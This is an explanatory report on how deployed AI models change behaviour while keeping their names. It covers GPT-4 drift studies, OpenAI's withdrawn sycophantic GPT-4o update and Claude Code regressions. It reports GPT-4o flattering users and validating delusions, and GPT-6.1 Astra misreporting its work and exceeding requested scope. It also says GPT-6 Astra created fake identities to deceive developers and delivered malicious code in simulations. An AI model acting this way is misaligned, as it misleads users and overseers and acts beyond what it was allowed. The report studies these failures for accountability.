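The revised edition added 500 composites, picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000, which is why its figures are 84% for March and 51% for June. The June figures in the two editions agree exactly, since 12 correct primes and 499 correct composites make 511 out of 1,000. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites.

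This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the March version missed nearly all composites. Their numbers were probably harder. To rule out shortcuts, they left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes about 95% of the composites in that range. About two thirds of all composites in the range end in an even digit or a 5, and Chen and colleagues report that the March version recognised such numbers. A model that called only these numbers composite would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March.

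The March score is not good evidence that GPT-4 could test whether a number is prime. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its March answers by hand, found the logic mostly sound and counted seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model typically listed the possible divisors and then ruled them all out without doing any division. Still, the June version did get worse in one respect. Its answers were useless because they were nearly the same for every number.

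### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They say a model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which is so expensive that vendors do not repeat it. Vendors then regularly adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and can bring out or suppress a capability. An update may therefore change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its capabilities.

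In the programming test, the prompt asked for code only, but the June version of GPT-4 put the marks that chat windows use to display code around its programs. Because these marks are not valid Python, far fewer programs worked as delivered in June than in March. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first edition had counted these programs as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct. For the revised edition, the researchers removed the extra text and ran the programs again. GPT-4's success rate was then 52% in March and 70% in June, so it had become better at programming.

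The happy number results are harder to interpret. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6% in March, but only from 32.0% to 35.2% in June. Without that request, the June version was slightly more accurate. With it, the average reply shrank from 2,163 characters in March to 10 in June, so the June version was evidently skipping the steps. It may still have been able to do them if asked differently. Narayanan and Kapoor said in an October 2023 talk that slightly different prompts were now needed to bring out a capability, but the study did not test this for happy numbers. They also claimed only that there was no evidence of lost capability, not that GPT-4 had lost none.

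For an operator, it may make little practical difference whether a model has lost ability or only changed how it formats its answers. Suppose a company's software runs GPT-4's code directly. After the switch to the June version, most of the programs stop working because the model now puts formatting marks around its code, even though the code itself is better. One line of code that removes the marks would fix the problem, but somebody first has to find the cause. The developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but asked how people were "meant to build dependable software" on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. Operators could keep using the March snapshot, but OpenAI maintained old snapshots for only a few months.

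This kind of fault still occurs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude versions, found that some models added explanations even though the prompt asked for code only. Such problems did not show up in overall correctness scores.

A change in behaviour can also make a model's work harder to check. When asked whether 17077 is prime, GPT-4 in March set out four steps and correctly concluded that it is. In June it replied "No", with no steps. A user who relied on reading the steps had lost her means of noticing that the new answer was wrong. In Leveson's terms, the update removed feedback that she needed to correct her process model.

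### Repeated measurements since 2023

Later studies have found improvement, decline and fluctuation, with no general trend. Medical researchers ran several of them, usually through the ordinary chat website, where they could not choose which version of the model they tested.

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvement. It tested "GPT-4" in ChatGPT on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with multiple-choice options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison without options, meaning no sign of a real difference, but this must be an error. GPT-4 got 26 more questions right, and the test used would give a p-value of about 0.01 at most for a gain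 of that size.

The improvement may be partly due to how the test was set up. The questions were already public in 2023, so later versions may have been trained on them. The researchers also enabled web browsing in both rounds and asked each question only once.

In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 the same 102 questions on day 1, day 15 and day 180, and found that its accuracy did not change in a consistent direction. It got 47, 47 and then 50 of the 51 true-or-false questions right, and 46, 47 and then 43 of the 51 multiple-choice questions. Between day 15 and day 180, seven multiple-choice answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. With so few questions, chance could account for most of these changes.

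In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, researchers put 12 clinical scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further away.

Over shorter periods, the amount of change depends on the task. *AI in respiratory care* reports that six chatbots answered lung-disease questions about equally well on seven consecutive days. Political judgements seem less stable. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers had chatbots repeatedly score a president's actions in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After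 25 days, scores from Gemini and several Claude configurations had moved by about 0.5 to 0.6 points, less than the 0.7 to 0.9 points separating them from other models on the same day. The researchers caution that the election period may have increased the drift.

GPT-5's responses to users with delusions changed much more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used another AI model to play a troubled user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. They tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias, in October 2025 and compared the results with an earlier benchmark from August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o, tested in the same two months, had hardly changed, so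 a difference in method is less likely to explain the reversal. GPT-5 had improved, but anyone relying on the August results would have had a badly outdated picture of it.

Even a dated snapshot may not behave identically a year later. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founders' names and universities. The April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 received the same 5,400 prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. Both times it offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium in 2026 was about four fifths as large as in 2025. Facchini suspects a change in how OpenAI serves the model but could not identify the cause. The 2025 round did not record which version OpenAI's servers reported, so the only evidence that both rounds used the same snapshot is the saved program code.

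*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 to evaluate other AI agents. In eight runs in May 2026, the evaluator strongly influenced the agents' preferences. In eight runs of the same test in June, the measured influence was exactly zero every time. The researchers call a silent update the only plausible explanation, but they have no direct evidence of one. The snapshot could also have begun to format its replies in a way the test software couldn't read, much as in the 2023 programming test, which would still be a change in behaviour but a far less interesting one.

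These results also lack a common scale. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews several studies of drift in deployed models, including those by Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues, and notes that none gives the smallest change it could have detected. So when a study of 51 questions finds no significant change, an operator cannot tell whether the model stayed the same or the test was too small to detect a difference.

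## What went wrong when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company had no release test for this behaviour, and it released the update even though some of its testers had doubts. OpenAI explained how it had trained and checked the update, whereas outsiders had to infer what changed in ChatGPT in 2023 from its answers alone.

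OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout could have talked with the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt and then the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

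*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reply to a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. The model called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, recommended putting $30,000 into it. People posted such replies because they were absurd, so the replies don't show how the model usually behaved. More worryingly, OpenAI itself wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

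### How the training went wrong

OpenAI fine-tunes its chat models first on examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal shapes what the model learns.

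The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had developed separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. The update also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

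A simple calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose training scores each reply like this:

score = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user approval

In a made-up example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the primary reward has the remaining 0.8, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval's weight is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses when that weight passes one third. If approval started with no weight, two changes that each added 0.2 would both pass when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

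OpenAI explains the problem tentatively, calling its account an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part". It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model without the new reward, which would have been the obvious way to check its explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose investigation drew on Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

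It is less clear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described such feedback as a normal part of training. Three days later, OpenAI wrote that the update had introduced an additional reward based on this feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI was apparently using the data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years.

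Removing one reward would not solve the underlying problem, because people's opinions of answers influence much of a chatbot's training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its responses instead of giving better ones. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix.

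### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI's engineers produced many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company called the one it released HH. OpenAI had four kinds of check that might have stopped HH's release.

OpenAI's offline evaluations test a model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. HH generally did well, including on the tests of behaviour. But no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet added their work to the process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

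OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track its overall progress than to block a particular model. A model that encouraged an honest user's bad plan could pass all of these tests.

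In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version, HH, to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got HH liked it, and four employees told the Times that these users were more likely to return to it daily. This was weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups in the test. The model could have done well by becoming either more helpful or more flattering.

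Only the expert testers, employees who talk with each new model before launch to judge how it behaves, gave a warning. OpenAI calls this testing a "vibe check". It says that some of the testers felt HH was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about its tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a much more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never entered the formal test results. In either case, OpenAI's managers gave more weight to good numbers than to their colleagues' unease, which the company later called "the wrong call".

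Users' complaints exposed the problem within a weekend, although users in the A/B test had liked HH. A rating may record only whether one answer pleased someone, while a person who gets lavish praise for every idea can notice the pattern. OpenAI's first explanation is consistent with this. The company acknowledged that it had focused on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained loudly were also not a typical sample, so most users may still have liked HH.

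In Leveson's terms, OpenAI was a controller with a false process model, because it thought it was releasing a subtle improvement. Its main source of feedback could not correct that belief, because the fault made the feedback more positive.

### What the model's agreement was worth

Before the update, someone who asked ChatGPT about a plan could reasonably treat its approval as weak evidence that the plan was good. After the update, approval meant much less. Suppose that half of a user's plans are good, and that the old model approves 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Its approval then raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 69%. If the new model approves 98% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones, its approval raises the chance only to 52%. A user who doesn't know about the change will still take it as 69%. (These figures are invented too.)

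She is also unlikely to discover her mistake quickly. The insurer's staff would at least learn of a missed deadline, but this user gets the answer she hoped for and so has little reason to check it. The stakes could be high, because OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. This doesn't show how much weight those people gave to the model's agreement.

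OpenAI had disclosed the update. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on launch day that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The company later said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its notes had contained too little information. A longer note might not have helped much, since OpenAI did not realise how sycophantic the model had become, but the company could have told users that some testers found the new tone odd.

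The rollback may have created another false belief. OpenAI told users that they had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, released in late March and called GG inside the company, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A user who had read that the problem was fixed had reason to trust the model's agreement again, and GG's milder flattery would have been harder to notice than HH's.

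### How sycophantic was it, and did it harm anyone?

The public evidence on HH's behaviour consists mainly of examples. Neither of OpenAI's explanations gives a score for HH's sycophancy or compares it with that of GG or any earlier version. OpenAI's release process had no test to measure sycophancy before the launch, and the company withdrew HH within about five days, which left outsiders little time to run tests. Later measurements of GPT-4o, such as those by Kirgis and colleagues, do not cover HH because it was no longer available.

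The evidence of harm is more serious but is not specific to HH. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, but HH was in service for only a few days. One of the first warning signs came in March, before HH was released, when Altman received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The cases are therefore better evidence about a run of agreeable versions than about the one OpenAI withdrew. Reporters also find such cases one at a time, so the number is weak evidence of how common they were or whether the people would have fallen ill anyway.

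After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures describe users of a later model, and without a comparable figure from April, they cannot show what the update did.

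In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Since HH made people more likely to come back each day, it might have made these outcomes more common. But the heaviest users may have used ChatGPT more because they were already lonely or distressed, and HH lasted only a few days, compared with a month in the study.

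### OpenAI's promises and its record since

OpenAI promised several changes on 2 May 2025. The most important concerned what could stop a release and what users would learn about it:

- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good.
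- It would proactively announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain the known limitations of incremental updates.

OpenAI wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers' judgements more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version before launch.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to announce changes. On 12 May 2025 it listed a small change to GPT-4o's instructions about when to generate images. In June it announced an update to its voice feature and warned that users might hear unintended sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But it had not listed the o4-mini snapshot that it rolled back that month, and it was weeks late in listing the January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time. Both lapses came to light when OpenAI reported fixing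 the changes. Unannounced changes that needed no fix could have gone unnoticed, so the notes can't show how often the company breaks its promise.

In six entries on changes to its Instant models between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI described better tone, clearer answers or better support for people in distress, but named no known limitations in the new answers. In January 2026, for example, it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality "more conversational". A user could not tell from that description whether the model would also agree with her more often, which is what users needed to know in April 2025.

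These entries are more detailed than the one-line note of November 2024, but the promise may not be the reason, because OpenAI had already written long entries in January and March 2025. In the March entry, for the update that Hill and Valentino-DeVries call GG, OpenAI described better coding and instruction-following and a more collaborative manner, but did not mention sycophancy.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH also continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, because the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. Daily use can reflect a useful product, as OpenAI argues, but HH had also done well on that measure.

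### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The promise to block launches was tested more publicly on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked.

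*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) gives further details from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These faults matter especially in an agent, a model that operates software on a user's behalf, because the user relies on its reports to know what it has done. Users who had learned to trust an earlier version's reports would have found it hard to notice that the reports had become less reliable.

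Like HH, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in a way that OpenAI wanted. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain said there was a trade-off between staying within the scope of a request and avoiding laziness. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle is of little use, but training it to persist may also teach it to continue when it should ask.

This time OpenAI had tests that measured the relevant faults, and it acted on the results before launch. One of the faults was deception, which OpenAI had named in May 2025 as grounds for blocking a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the cancellation came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's decision to cancel despite such drawbacks is fairly good evidence that it will now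 hold back a model over its behaviour.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence about smaller updates. Astra was a flagship model with measurable and potentially dangerous faults, whereas HH was a routine update that scored well but made a few testers uneasy. To tell whether OpenAI has learned the main lesson of April 2025, we would need to know what it does when an update scores well and only testers object. If OpenAI held back a minor update for that reason, the public might never hear of it.

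Jackson agrees with the decision but objects that OpenAI made it alone. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models, and that governments should assess whether a model is safe enough. He also points out that OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults. Outsiders, he notes, have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the result.

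After OpenAI cancelled the release, customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which had launched on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on the day of the cancellation that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to judge how it would behave outside one, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The version that stayed in service had a problem similar to the one that had led OpenAI to reject its successor, as with GG in 2025.

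## What else can change while a model keeps its name?

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o for the update it withdrew in April 2025, but many later complaints about Claude, ChatGPT and Grok turned out to involve settings, system prompts, routers or serving software.

The software used to run a model can greatly affect its performance. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, which surprised OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled when the company ran the model with different software, which kept its earlier reasoning available and condensed long histories. With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official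 leaderboard had got past the first.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands using whichever Claude model the user has chosen. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product. None of them affected the API, so the service changed for people who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code but not for operators who called the same model directly.

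Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model computes before it answers, can also change. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the extra thinking used up customers' usage limits. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its own tests, medium effort made the models slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks.

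Anthropic announced the change in a Claude Code dialog that explained the new default and the reason for it, and users could change the setting with a short command. When people complained, the company added a startup notice and an on-screen effort selector, and brought back a keyword for extra thinking. Most users still kept the medium default. On 7 April, after further complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default and gave the newer Opus 4.7 an even higher one.

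This doesn't show that most users preferred medium. Some surely did, since a quick answer is good enough for many tasks. Others may have closed the dialog without reading it, or read it in March and forgotten it by the time they had a hard problem. Anthropic doesn't say how many users fell into each group. The users who persuaded it to reverse the decision said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks, but people who complain probably care more about quality than the average user does. Even someone who read the dialog carefully could be left with an outdated belief about Claude Code, because she would know that it now thought less but not which of her tasks it would now get wrong.

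### How Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning

On 26 March Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of this text, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. It deletes the copy after a period of inactivity and must then process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user left a session of 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for an hour, her next message would consume a significant part of her usage limit.

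Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to do this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning each time. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a payments program. The model works out that it must leave one file alone because another team's software depends on it. The developer then takes a 90-minute lunch break. A few messages after she returns, the history still contains the model's edits but not its reason for avoiding that file, so the model may now edit the file. The developer has no reason to expect this, because the whole conversation is still on her screen.

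Users said Claude was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Some also complained that their usage limits were running out faster than before. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this seemingly unrelated problem, because each request with reasoning removed no longer matched the cached copy and had to be processed in full.

The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It failed only in sessions that had been idle, which few tests would cover. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code.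 Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The ARC-AGI-3 result makes it more believable that losing earlier reasoning could do so much damage. It is only indirect evidence, since it concerns another company's model playing games, and OpenAI had also changed a second setting. Anthropic gives no figure for how much worse Claude Code performed in the sessions the bug affected.

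### An instruction to be brief

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tended to write at length. This helped it with hard problems but used more tokens, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps where it reads a file or runs a command) and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

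While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one evaluation, the length limits accounted for a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April, after four days.

Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day would naturally have blamed the new model for its terse replies. But someone who stayed with Opus 4.6, perhaps to avoid surprises, got the same instruction, because users could not choose the version of the prompt.

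A 3% drop on a single evaluation is weak evidence. Earlier tests had shown no drop, and Anthropic doesn't say what the figure means for ordinary programming work. It still describes the instruction's effect on intelligence as outsized, and says the harm came from the instruction in combination with other prompt changes. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after 20 April and got better results by countering them. He quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the word limits that Anthropic says it removed, so both accounts may be correct.

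### Why the overlap hid the causes

The effort change and the caching bug overlapped for twelve days. The length limits began six days after the bug ended. The next table shows what four imaginary users of Opus 4.6 would have experienced, assuming that each installed updates immediately.

| User of Opus 4.6 | 4–25 March | 26 March – 6 April | 7–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–19 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
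| Default effort, short sessions | Less thinking | Less thinking | Normal | Normal | Length limits |
| High effort, returns to old sessions | Normal | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Length limits |
| Default effort, returns to old sessions | Less thinking | Less thinking and lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Length limits |
| Operator calling the API | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

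On 1 April, raising the effort setting would have worked for the person in the top row, and she could have advised everyone to do the same. The person in the second row already had it on high and was still having trouble. When Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April, the third user still had a forgetful assistant and would reasonably have concluded that the fix had failed. The API operator could have correctly told all of them that the model, Opus 4.6, had not changed.

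Anthropic had the same difficulty, because the complaints together looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. It began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of Claude Code reproduced the faults, and many employees were using test versions that differed from the public one. Anthropic's beliefs about its own product were also out of date, and for several weeks its customers were better informed about Claude Code than it was. According to InfoQ, Fortune reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

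One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, covering 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had started editing code before studying it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

Reddit users also raised a problem that the postmortem leaves out. Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Claude model, and they say it does so more often than people expect and shows it only in detailed logs. If they are right, someone who selected Opus may be relying on Haiku's work. One commenter pointed out that a person at the keyboard can notice and correct a drop in quality, but in an automated process the error may not surface until three tasks later.

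Some commenters suspected that Anthropic had removed old reasoning to save money and used speed as an excuse. In its explanation, Anthropic mentioned both speed and what users pay to resume a session, and it told Fortune that the whole industry is short of computing power. The motive matters mainly because it affects what users should expect next. A bug is unlikely to recur in the same form, but a vendor short of computing power has an ongoing reason to make its models think less.

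Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to test every change to the system prompt on each model separately, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence. It also opened a social media account to explain its product decisions. It did not promise to announce every change to the system prompt, which one commenter on the forum Hacker News had requested. The commenter objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt and then changed the prompt without telling anyone.

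### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Something similar had happened to Anthropic the summer before, in the software that runs the models. This time the API was affected as well. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's postmortem, which describes three bugs:

- A routing error linked to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, degraded some answers from Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to that model.
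- A wrong setting on some of the servers caused errors while the models were choosing words. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, disturbed the step that selects the likeliest next words. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic did not intend any of this. The bugs were hard to find partly because the company runs Claude on chips from several manufacturers, and each bug caused different symptoms, at different rates, on different machines. Someone who sent the same question twice might have got a corrupted answer and then a good one.

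People who relied on Claude went without an explanation for about a month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, dates the start of the Sonnet 4 problem to 5 August. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, and on 9 September it described two bugs and said it had fixed both. It was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added that one of the bugs had also affected an older model, Opus 3, and on 17 September it published a full account describing three bugs. An operator who had read only the 9 September notice would not have known that Opus 4.1 had been faulty in late August, and might have kept trusting work it produced then.

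In the postmortem, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of heavy demand, time of day or server load. The company was evidently responding to a suspicion that it made Claude worse when too many people were using it. Users who suspected this had noticed a real change but misjudged its cause.

In April 2026, Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. In the same post, the company explained that it had chosen a default setting that was slightly less intelligent in its own tests. The two statements are consistent if "model" means the weights and the default setting is part of the product. But this distinction is of little use to someone whose program no longer works, and she could easily think the assurance covers more than it does.

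Vendors keep working on this layer even when nothing is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten much of the low-level code that runs its calculations, to make the model cheaper to run. Nothing suggests that the rewrite changed the model's answers, and most users will never need to know about it.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI started testing a router that moved sensitive and emotional conversations to a different model. A paying customer could choose GPT-4o, write about her grief and get a reply from GPT-5 or a reasoning model. After customers protested, OpenAI's Nick Turley said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router assessed each message separately, that a switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

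OpenAI made the change so that models that could handle distress more carefully would answer people who might be in danger. GPT-4o had a record of agreeing too readily. The company had mentioned the plan beforehand in general terms, but users could not tell from that which of their messages the router had moved. One customer quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Nield wrote that it was "not particularly clear when the switches happen" and that users could not turn the system off.

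Letting users ask which model is active is a weak form of notice, because people ask only if they already suspect something. The answer may also be wrong for earlier replies, because the question is a new, unemotional message and the router may have switched back to the default model by then. Turley did not say whether ChatGPT would also name the model that wrote the previous reply.

Users here were mistaken about which model was answering. A user who found GPT-4o suddenly less warm might have thought that OpenAI had retrained it, or that she had said something wrong. OpenAI announced no end date for the router, and in October it changed where the router sent people in acute distress.

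### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone edited the reply bot's system prompt. Grok then began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

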